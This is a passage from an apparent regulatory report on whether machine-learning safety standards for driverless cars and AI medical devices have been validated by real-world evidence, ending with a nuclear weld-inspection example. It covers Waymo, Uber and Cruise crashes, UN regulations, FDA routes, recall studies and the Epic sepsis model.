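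Hitting a pedestrian at 40 miles per hour scores 3 for severity, and driving in a city at night could score 4 for exposure. With no driver, controllability scores 3, so the hazard gets ASIL D. If the engineers assume that an attentive test driver would usually brake in time, which was wrong in Tempe, controllability falls to 2 and the hazard gets ASIL C.

ASIL D calls for strict measures against problems such as a broken camera, a memory fault or a coding error. But Uber's sensors worked, and the software braked late because Uber had programmed it to. It is also doubtful whether ISO 26262 covered the test system, because the edition then in force applied to series-production passenger cars, according to Borg and colleagues.

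ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. Engineers look for gaps in the specification, such as failing to account for pedestrians outside crossings, and for weak performance, such as a network that cannot tell a person with a bicycle from a vehicle. They then identify the conditions that would expose these weaknesses, such as a dark road where the bicycle may obscure the person's outline.

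The engineers test the hazardous scenarios they know about and change the design where necessary. Uber, for example, could have kept an object's movement history when its label changed, or restricted the operational design domain to daylight. The engineers also have to use simulation and road tests to search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. It is hard to know when to stop searching. ISO 21448 requires the developer to set a criterion for acceptable risk but does not give a number.

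UL 4600 was written for vehicles with no human driver to help. Adelard thought well of its lists of topics and pitfalls. These would have pushed Uber to justify, in its safety case, relying on a test driver to stay alert for hours and switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

The developer also chooses "safety performance indicators", which are measurements that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. If one claim is that the software labels people consistently, the developer could count how often the label for the same person changes. In Tempe, that count might have given a warning well before anyone was hurt, but indicators only help if somebody picks the right ones and acts on them.

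ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network itself. The developer turns a requirement for the vehicle, such as not hitting people at night, into requirements for the network, which might include a minimum detection distance and a maximum miss rate for people who are walking, cycling or pushing a bicycle. The developer works out what data the network needs, tests the network on separate data and analyses its errors. Some errors need more training images, while others need a safeguard outside the network, such as a radar that triggers the brakes for any large object ahead, however the network labels it. The developer also has to monitor the network in service. Like the other three standards, ISO/PAS 8800 lets the developer set the maximum miss rate.

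Together, the four standards could have led engineers to every design problem that the NTSB found. This is weaker evidence for the standards than it sounds, because after a crash it is easy to find a clause that would have helped. A better test would be whether engineers who follow the clauses find problems before they hurt anyone.

### A UN rule for traffic jams

None of the four standards is law, but UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, is binding in the countries that apply it. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. At first the regulation allowed this only up to 60 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice meant traffic jams on motorways.

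Regulation 157 is much more precise than the four standards. Suppose another car cuts in ahead and is slower by v metres per second. The system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs v²/(2 × 6) metres to lose an extra speed of v. Dividing by v gives the first term of the limit, v/(2 × 6) seconds, and the added 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes reach full force. For a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The system must also avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of the car at up to 5 km/h. An assessor can test both requirements on a track.

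In June 2022 the UN voted to raise the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allow automatic lane changes from January 2023. It had very little operating experience to draw on. Honda had leased 100 cars with such a system in Japan, and Mercedes had started selling its version in Germany only the month before. Few cars have used the regulation since. BMW introduced a system in 2024, and Mercedes paused its system in January 2026 when it revised the S-Class.

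The original limit made sense for an early rule, because a mistake in the formula would do less harm in a traffic jam than at full motorway speed. But few drivers will pay thousands of euros for a system that works only in traffic jams, so the limit also reduced the operating experience the UN would have needed to judge whether raising it was safe.

### The newer UN regulation

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved two texts on automated driving systems in general, including driverless cars on city streets. One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt through their own rules.

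The other text, draft Regulation 185, will bind the countries that apply it, but it was not yet in force in December 2026. The official notice, dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

Both texts require a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system and a safety case, and to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must also report "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

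This is close to UL 4600's approach and almost the opposite of the cut-in formula. It suits city streets, where nobody could list all the situations to test. But two assessors may disagree about the same safety case, and the guidance meant to help them was still a draft in mid-2026. A revised version was expected in September (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). China plans more detailed provisions in its own rules.

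The reporting duty could be more valuable than the safety case. If regulators keep both, they can check a manufacturer's claims against what its cars later do. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA called the regulations "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework", not a definitive validation of the technology.

### Waymo's crash record

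Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
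|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row is based on only 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. If the benchmark is exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93, which gives an interval of about 84 to 97 per cent.

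Small changes in how Waymo classifies crashes could affect the 95 per cent figure. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if the police report confirms it, and marks the crash as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Six more serious crashes would lower the figure to 84 per cent.

The benchmark is a bigger source of uncertainty. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the injury row, it also raises the human rate, because people do not report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent.

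The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, independently compared Waymo with human drivers, using about 50 million miles that Waymo drove up to the end of 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06 (confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). They found only one crash with a pedestrian, too few to tell whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers at avoiding such crashes.

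The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo gives more weight to busy streets, while Teoh and colleagues cover the whole urban area. Waymo has 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than the higher benchmark and 47 per cent fewer than the lower one. The lower benchmark is biased against Waymo, whose figures include injuries that nobody reported to the police.

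Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly answers this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

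Empty cars also account for some of Waymo's reduction in injuries, but probably only a small part. Nearly half of its cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. But Waymo's airbags deploy even in empty cars, and the reduction in crashes that set off airbags is as large as the reduction in injuries.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that aggregate figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. An average can hide a rare situation that the cars handle badly. In 2026 the NTSB began investigating a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

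Waymo also combines results from every version of its software, so the figures are better evidence about how the company works than about the version now on the road. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low, although that mileage is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation.

None of these criticisms seems strong enough to overturn the main result. In the places where Waymo operated, its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver.

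### Reports without mileage

Both comparisons depend on the Standing General Order, under which the US road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. At first, companies had to report any physical contact. They also sent several reports about some crashes, so Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. After excluding incidents that did not belong in the study, they judged 78 per cent of the rest too minor for a person to report.

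An amendment in June 2025 set damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. This should save researchers a lot of reading, but they cannot directly compare the number of reports before and after the change. The amendment also removed postcodes from the form, but NHTSA restored them that September.

The order's main weakness is that it does not require companies to report how far they drive. Infobae found 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records, a figure that is hard to interpret without the mileage. Waymo publishes its miles voluntarily, while other companies publish few figures or none. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, which works for every company but cannot show which one crashes more often. IIHS president David Harkey warned, in a statement quoted by CBT News, that the present system is not good enough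 for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

For anyone evaluating a standard, there is another gap. The order doesn't require companies to state which standards they followed.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. An engineering firm hired by Cruise found that her legs were in view of one of the car's cameras the whole time.

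Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, but it was dangerous here because the software had lost track of the pedestrian. ISO 21448's search for unknown hazardous scenarios is supposed to find such combinations, and so is a UL 4600 safety case that covers what the car does after a collision.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, but the authorities found out because there was video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The omission matters for the new UN regulation because a safety case that depends on reports from service is unreliable if the company doesn't report honestly.

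The IIHS data include 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues did not have comparable mileage data, so they could not calculate a crash rate or tell whether Cruise's cars were generally more dangerous than Waymo's.

### What the record reveals about the standards

| Evidence | Clauses it bears on | Conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | ISO 21448 on gaps in the specification; UL 4600 on test drivers | Impossible for three of the four standards, which did not exist yet |
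| Cruise, 2023 | ISO 21448 on unknown scenarios; UL 4600 on hazards and incident reports | NHTSA's penalty concerned reporting, not conformity with a standard |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 on monitoring in service | Waymo's safety page cites its own safety case and claims conformity with none of the four |
| Cars approved under Regulation 157 | The tests for cut-ins and pedestrians | Required for approval |

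The cars known for certain to have met a written rule have driven too little for us to learn much about the rule. Waymo's cars have driven many miles, but its safety page makes no claim linking those miles to a standard.

Waymo's engineers may follow much of the four standards without saying so publicly. The company's results could also come from expensive sensors, staff who advise the cars remotely, or its slow expansion from one city to the next. Cruise's collapse also gave Waymo a strong reason to be careful. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed, and Waymo has little commercial reason to try.

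Having a safety case does not explain the difference between the two companies either. Cruise had publicly described its safety case and safety management system, and it operated in the same city as Waymo under the same regulators. One severe crash is not enough to rank the companies, but it shows that having a safety case is not sufficient. It matters more whether the arguments in it are right and whether anyone outside the company has tested them.

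It is therefore reasonable to conclude that driverless cars with ML components can have a much better injury record than average human drivers, even if their developer doesn't publicly claim conformity to the standards. The Uber and Cruise crashes are evidence that the newer standards address real problems, but there is still no good evidence that following those standards makes a car safer.

Regulation 185 may produce some evidence, because each approved manufacturer will have to supply both a safety case and reports from service. But the regulation's benchmark is a competent and careful driver, whereas the human drivers in Waymo's comparison include people who were drunk or distracted. A car could do better than those drivers and still fall short of the UN's requirement. Waymo has modelled an alert, sober driver in simulation, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because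 nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

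## What has the experience of medical devices shown?

Hundreds of manufacturers sell AI medical devices, whereas one company supplies most of the published record on driverless cars. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI devices it has authorised in its public *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 after the September update, 1,230 of them in radiology. The real number is probably a little higher, because the list omits recent devices until the FDA has published their summaries.

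Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 (96 per cent) reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use and be as safe and effective as the existing one, and any new technology in it must not raise different questions of safety. Another 40 devices took the De Novo route, for novel products of low to moderate risk. The remaining 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires clinical evidence.

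Equivalence spares companies from repeating old studies, but errors can add up. If each new device could miss one more case in 100 than its predecessor and still count as equivalent, the fifth successor could miss five more in 100 than the original. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) also point out that many of the earlier devices had no rigorous clinical validation.

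### IEC 62304 and ISO 14971

Some hospital software tracks patients' heart rate, blood pressure and breathing, and warns nurses when someone is becoming dangerously unstable. Under IEC 62304, the company that makes it first gives the software a safety class. Class A is for software that cannot contribute to an injury, B for software that could contribute to a minor one, and C for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. A missed warning could kill a patient, so this software is in Class C. The company then has to plan the work, write requirements, design the software down to its smallest units, and test the units and the whole. It also has to control versions, assess changes and investigate reported problems.

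The current text of IEC 62304 dates from 2006, with an amendment in 2015, and has no requirements for training data. Its scope also excludes validation of the finished device. A company can therefore comply with the standard without finding out how many unstable patients its software misses.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, comes closer to answering that question. The company identifies hazards, such as missed warnings and so many false ones that nurses stop responding. It estimates how likely and severe the harm would be and compares the risk with limits it has set in advance. It must try to reduce the risk through safer design first, then through protective measures, and only then through warnings in the manual. It weighs the remaining risk against the benefit, and after launch it must collect information from use and revisit its estimates. The standard does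 not set the limits, so two companies could accept different numbers of patients the device misses.

In 2023 the British Standards Institution and its American counterpart for medical equipment, AAMI, published BS/AAMI 34971, guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the same steps but lists hazards that a team used to pumps and scanners might overlook, including biased data, models that change in use, and overtrust. When the company estimates the risk from overtrust, it has to allow for nurses checking on patients less often, but the guidance gives no figure for this.

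IEC has struggled to revise IEC 62304. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, a first attempt at a second edition had been withdrawn by early 2022. IEC's *Health software*, the record of the new attempt, shows that the working draft was approved in April 2025 to become a committee draft. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) explains that two levels would replace the three classes, and the stricter level would cover the present classes B and C.

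The revision will probably change little for AI. The software company IntuitionLabs reports that a working draft from July 2026 puts the AI guidance in an annex with no new mandatory requirements. That is a cautious choice while the methods are unsettled, but a company could still comply without examining its training data.

### What a declaration of conformity replaces

The FDA keeps a database of standards it recognises. Each entry is for a particular edition and states whether the FDA recognises all of it. If the FDA recognises only part, the entry identifies the clauses the FDA leaves out, for example because they conflict with its own rules or because it doubts their scientific basis.

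A company that has met a recognised standard can submit a signed declaration of conformity to the FDA. If the standard sets both a test and a pass mark, the FDA will usually accept the declaration in place of the full test data. If the standard lets the company choose the method or the pass mark, it must explain its choice and may have to supply results. Falsifying a declaration is illegal.

The FDA recognises IEC 62304, and under its 2023 guidance on software, a company can declare that it follows the standard instead of describing how it develops and maintains software and controls versions. The company still has to submit its requirements, risk assessment and test results. The makers of the warning software therefore cannot use the declaration as evidence that the network detects unstable patients, and the FDA has to judge that from their own study.

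### Approving updates in advance

The general standards leave open when a retrained model needs a new assessment. For medical devices, the FDA addresses this through predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A company describes future updates in its first application, and the FDA authorises them together with the device. The final guidance for AI devices was issued on 4 December 2024, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

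For the warning software, the process might run as follows:

1. The company describes the change. It will retrain the network with data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms.
2. It writes a protocol that covers where the new data will come from, how it will keep the test data separate, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will install the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the change, including how several updates might interact.
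4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. The company retrains and tests the network. If the new version meets every criterion, the company can release it without a new application, but must document the change and update the labelling where necessary. If the new version fails, the plan does not authorise its release.

The plan permits a version that raises fewer false alarms and detects at least as many unstable patients. It does not permit a version that claims to predict instability 15 minutes ahead, even if the prediction is accurate, because that is a new use the FDA has not reviewed. The FDA used nearly the same two examples in a 2019 discussion paper. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

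How much protection the plan gives depends on the criteria in the protocol. Suppose the new version detects 90 per cent of unstable patients in the test, and the company wants 95 per cent confidence that the true figure is no more than d below that. It needs roughly

n = 1.645² × 0.9 × 0.1 / d²

unstable patients. This gives about 100 patients if d is five percentage points and about 600 if d is two. If one in 20 of the 600 is under 30 years old, the test includes only 30 such patients. A detection rate of 90 per cent among them would be compatible with a true rate as low as 81 per cent. An update could therefore pass while getting worse for young adults, unless the protocol sets a separate criterion for them and the company collects enough cases.

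Even so, a change control plan has an advantage over most of the documents on AI described so far. The company has to commit to a test and a pass mark before it sees the result, and an outside expert checks both.

### Ten principles and an unfinished guidance

In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (N88). Its ten principles include using data that represent the intended patients, keeping training and test data independent, testing under clinically relevant conditions, assessing how people and the AI perform together, and monitoring models after release. In *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025) found the ten principles "practically identical" to those that the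 American, British and Canadian regulators issued in 2021.

The agreement among so many regulators helps companies that sell in several countries. But the principles contain no thresholds, so the warning software's developers would again have to decide what "representative" means. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) links each principle to steps in a product's life and adds example evaluation metrics.

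The FDA's most detailed advice is also still a draft. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) announced it in January. According to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, the agency would like applications to include a description of the device, evidence of its performance, a risk management plan and labelling that explains the AI's limits. The FDA gave the final version lower priority for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is among the top priorities for fiscal 2027. More than 1,600 devices will have reached the market before the guidance is final.

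### Recalls and missing clinical studies

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024 with the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3 per cent) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

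The team then read the FDA's summaries to see whether each device had clinical validation. After adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made 53 per cent of the devices but had 92 per cent of the recalls.

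Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early. Another explanation is that these companies sell more units to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. A recall can also be a simple software correction, and a company may have no recalls because it never looks for problems.

A larger difficulty is that many AI devices are machines with an AI feature. Lee and colleagues' count includes 14 recalls for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical ones, which probably had little to do with machine learning. Their adjustment did not account for whether a device included hardware.

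Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did allow for it in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a clinical study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
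| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

In the raw figures, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to have been recalled as those with one. The difference shrank when Ren and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. They estimated that a typical radiology device with hardware and no safety reports had a 4.9 per cent chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study, and 3.7 per cent if it had one. The uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped almost completely. Hardware had a much clearer effect, multiplying the recall rate by about 4.5.

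So missing clinical evidence is probably connected to recalls, but the first study may have overstated the connection. Neither study can show that a clinical trial would have prevented a recall, because the companies that run trials may simply be more careful. Both sets of data end before the FDA finalised its guidance on change control plans, so they provide little evidence of whether those plans work.

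Recalls are an indirect measure of whether devices help patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had reported clinical performance studies for about half of the devices by the time of authorisation. Only 2 per cent of those studies involved a randomised trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Three of these measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. The search relied heavily on links in the FDA's summaries, so it may have missed trials that began later. Most of the other devices will have had some test of accuracy, but a program can read scans accurately without changing what happens to patients.

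### What adverse-event reports miss

The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions and injuries in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report certain events, and doctors can report them voluntarily. Like the federal crash reports on automated cars, MAUDE is limited because it does not record how much people use each device.

Many reports also contain too little detail. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events, and they could not tell whether it had contributed to another 148. A neural network's mistakes are especially likely to go unreported, because a radiologist who trusts a program's finding of "no bleeding" may never learn that it was wrong.

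Ren and colleagues combined MAUDE with safety notices from 18 European countries and still found nothing about 826 of their 903 devices. Those 826 included about half of the recalled devices (22 of 43). The team searched by company and device name, so it may have missed some matching reports.

Where reports existed, problems with how people used the device were among the most common, affecting 31 devices, 12 of which were recalled. Ren and colleagues found that such reports were associated with a higher risk of recall. But a manufacturer's safety notice may describe the same fault that led to the recall, so it would not necessarily have given an earlier warning. The finding still supports the attention that BS/AAMI 34971 and N88 give to overtrust and human performance.

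### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of medical AI involved a product that the FDA had not reviewed. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, included a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) independently tested the model on data from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

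Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 843 of them and missed the other 1,709, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, so staff would have had to investigate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. In 63 per cent of comparisons between a stay with sepsis and one without, the model gave the stay with sepsis the higher score. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent.

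Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model, which a hospital needs to do before using it. The study covered only one health system, and Epic later revised the model. But if a model works only after local tuning, somebody has to make sure each hospital tunes it and checks the result. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer would have had to treat a badly tuned model as a hazard and collect information about how the model performed in use.

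A 2016 law excludes some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device, so Epic did not need FDA authorisation if its model counted as decision support. In 2022 the FDA issued guidance that classed sepsis alarms as regulated medical devices, partly because doctors have little time to question them. In April 2024 it authorised a competing sepsis tool from Prenosis.

The FDA has since loosened its interpretation. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that, under January 2026 guidance, the agency no longer considers how automated the software is or how urgent the decision is. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) adds that the agency still considers whether a doctor can understand the basis of a recommendation. A sepsis model that nobody can interpret might therefore remain a regulated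 device, but more software will reach hospitals without any review.

### Gaps, weak application or lack of reach?

The FDA's process did not cover the sepsis model, so the model's failure is not evidence against the standards the FDA recognises. It does show that a standard does not protect people from products whose makers are not obliged to follow it.

The FDA had reviewed all the recalled devices, and the most likely problem here is a gap in the requirements. A company could follow IEC 62304 and ISO 14971, get 510(k) clearance without a prospective study in patients, and still know little about how its device performs in an ordinary hospital. Lee and colleagues propose requiring such studies or making clearances expire unless the company supplies confirming data.

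Poorly applied standards may also have contributed, but neither recall study recorded which standards the companies had followed or how well. Comparing manufacturers that follow the standards with those that don't would also be hard, because most manufacturers of medical software follow IEC 62304 and ISO 14971.

The US health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the recall figures. The figures come from the FDA's own public records, although researchers' counts differ. Lee and colleagues counted 60 recalled devices, while Ren and colleagues, who used an earlier cut-off and a different method, counted 43. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published evidence does not prove poor oversight, because the FDA also monitors devices in ways the public cannot see.

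On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests medical equipment, announced an FDA contract to analyse 12 months of data on how AI devices perform in American hospitals, test some of the devices itself and publish the results. The results could supply the information about use that MAUDE lacks.

The need for such monitoring may soon increase. Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI, but in August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating such devices. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, replied in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supported grading devices by how independently they act and how serious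 an error would be, but warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

The exchange is reasonable only if the monitoring works. ECRI will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027, and its year of data will cover only the devices those hospitals use.

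## Can one industry's experience validate a standard for another?

Nuclear plants have hardly any record of machine learning in safety roles, so Adelard advises ONR to evaluate what other sectors have learned. Aviation, driving and medicine have records, but these are mostly about products. To use them to support a standard, a regulator has to show that the standard helped in the first industry, which nobody has yet done for a machine learning standard. The regulator then has to show that it would help in the same way in the second industry.

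### How experience travels

Some experience passes from one industry to another through the standards themselves. Ladkin describes IEC 61508 as covering generally everything except avionics and medical equipment, and committees have adapted it to individual industries, as with ISO 26262 for cars. The adapted standards keep many of the original's methods, including the untested ones. Copying a requirement into several standards makes it look well established but adds no evidence that it works.

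Specialists also carry experience from one industry to another. The FAA commissioned Ferrell and Ferrell's *Software Service History Handbook* (2002), on using software's past service as evidence of its safety. They reviewed nuclear, military, medical and consumer sources and interviewed engineers in those fields. They found the most mature treatment in standards from Britain's Ministry of Defence and in work by Adelard, the consultancy that now advises ONR to learn from others. When the same specialists advise several industries, agreement between two standards may mean only that the same person influenced both.

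According to the Nuclear Industry Association, ONR planned to work with regulators outside the nuclear sector during its sandbox, partly to make regulation more consistent across industries.

### When does a record carry over?

Ferrell and Ferrell wrote for companies that want to put existing software into an aircraft, but much of their advice also applies to standards.

One industry's experience can validate a standard for another only if the operating conditions are similar. Ariane 5, a European rocket, reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. One function kept running after lift-off to suit an Ariane 4 launch sequence that was no longer used. On the first flight, in 1996, Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, the function produced a number too large to store, and the rocket went out of control and destroyed itself. Ferrell and Ferrell think a careful comparison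 of the two rockets would have revealed the fault. They are less hopeful that a comparison would have helped with the Patriot air defence system, which its designers expected to run for hours at a time against aircraft. In 1991 a crew in Saudi Arabia left it running for days to defend against ballistic missiles, its clock drifted, and it failed to stop a missile.

The failure modes have to match as well. DO-178C mainly guards against code that departs from its requirements. When a neural network fails, it typically misses something while its code runs correctly, so aviation's long record with DO-178C is weak evidence about ML, even in aviation.

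Exposure is easy to overstate. If only ten of the 10,000 copies of a program in use do a job like the proposed one, only those ten should count. Flight hours are the wrong measure for software that works only during landing.

A comparable safe state matters because many safety measures depend on one. A reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down, and a driverless car can usually stop, but an airliner has to keep flying. A standard that requires the AI to shut off when it receives unfamiliar inputs could work well in a chemical plant but be dangerous in an aircraft without a good backup.

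One industry's experience can validate a standard for another only if people in both report problems with similar honesty. Ferrell and Ferrell describe several ways reports go missing. Users work around a fault and stop mentioning it, suppliers don't ask for repeat reports, and some suppliers leave out faults their own staff found. A standard may then appear to work better in one industry because people there report fewer of their problems.

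### An AI weld reader with medical references

Suppose a nuclear operator wants an AI system to read weld radiographs, like the one in ONR's sandbox. The supplier also sells hospitals software that reads medical scans, and the operator offers the hospitals' experience with that software as evidence. The numbers in this example are invented.

The rules for separating training and test data carry over well. A developer of medical software should keep all the scans of one patient in the same set, because otherwise the network may score well by recognising a patient it has already seen. The weld developer should do the same with all the images of one weld. It may also need to keep together all the images of one welder's work, or all those from one X-ray machine, since they can share marks unrelated to defects.

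The design of a reader study can also carry over from medicine to weld inspection. In a typical medical study, several radiologists read the same scans with and without the software, some weeks apart so that they forget the cases. Researchers compare the readings with a diagnosis from another source, such as a biopsy. In a weld study, radiographers would read the images, and engineers could check for actual defects by cutting sample welds open. The study would show whether the software helps people find more defects, and whether they look less carefully at welds it has cleared.

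The hospitals' results are a different case. Suppose that in both hospitals and steel inspection, the software detects 90 per cent of abnormal images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal ones. This assumption is already generous, because a crack in steel looks nothing like a tumour. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 images of each kind.

| | Scans, 1 in 100 abnormal | Welds, 1 in 1,000 defective |
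|---|---|---|
| Found | 90 | 9 |
| Missed | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 495 | About 500 |
| Flags that are correct | 15% | 2% |

Among the flagged welds, the radiographer would find about 55 sound ones for every defective one, and might soon start dismissing the flags. Radiologists' willingness to act on flags would therefore be a poor guide to how radiographers would respond to them. Only about one in 9,500 cleared welds would be defective, mostly because so few welds were defective to begin with.

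A miss also has different consequences. A missed tumour can kill the patient, but it usually harms only that patient. If a faulty welding procedure produced the same unusual defect in 40 welds, the network might miss all 40, and several could fail in the same accident. But a plant has other barriers against a leak, so one bad weld may never hurt anyone.

Medical screening and weld inspection offer different chances to catch what the software misses. A patient with a missed tumour may return with symptoms or for the next screening, whereas a flawed weld shows no sign until it leaks and may be hard to reach once the plant is running. Before start-up, however, engineers can test a weld with ultrasound or X-ray it again from another angle without adding to a patient's radiation dose.

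The operator can therefore borrow the medical test methods but needs its own results. The supplier's conformity with medical standards would be evidence of orderly development, but not of how many cracks the network finds. Evidence from medical use is also limited, because the public data on recalls and adverse events provide little information about how often AI devices are wrong.

### Does failure-free service count as evidence?

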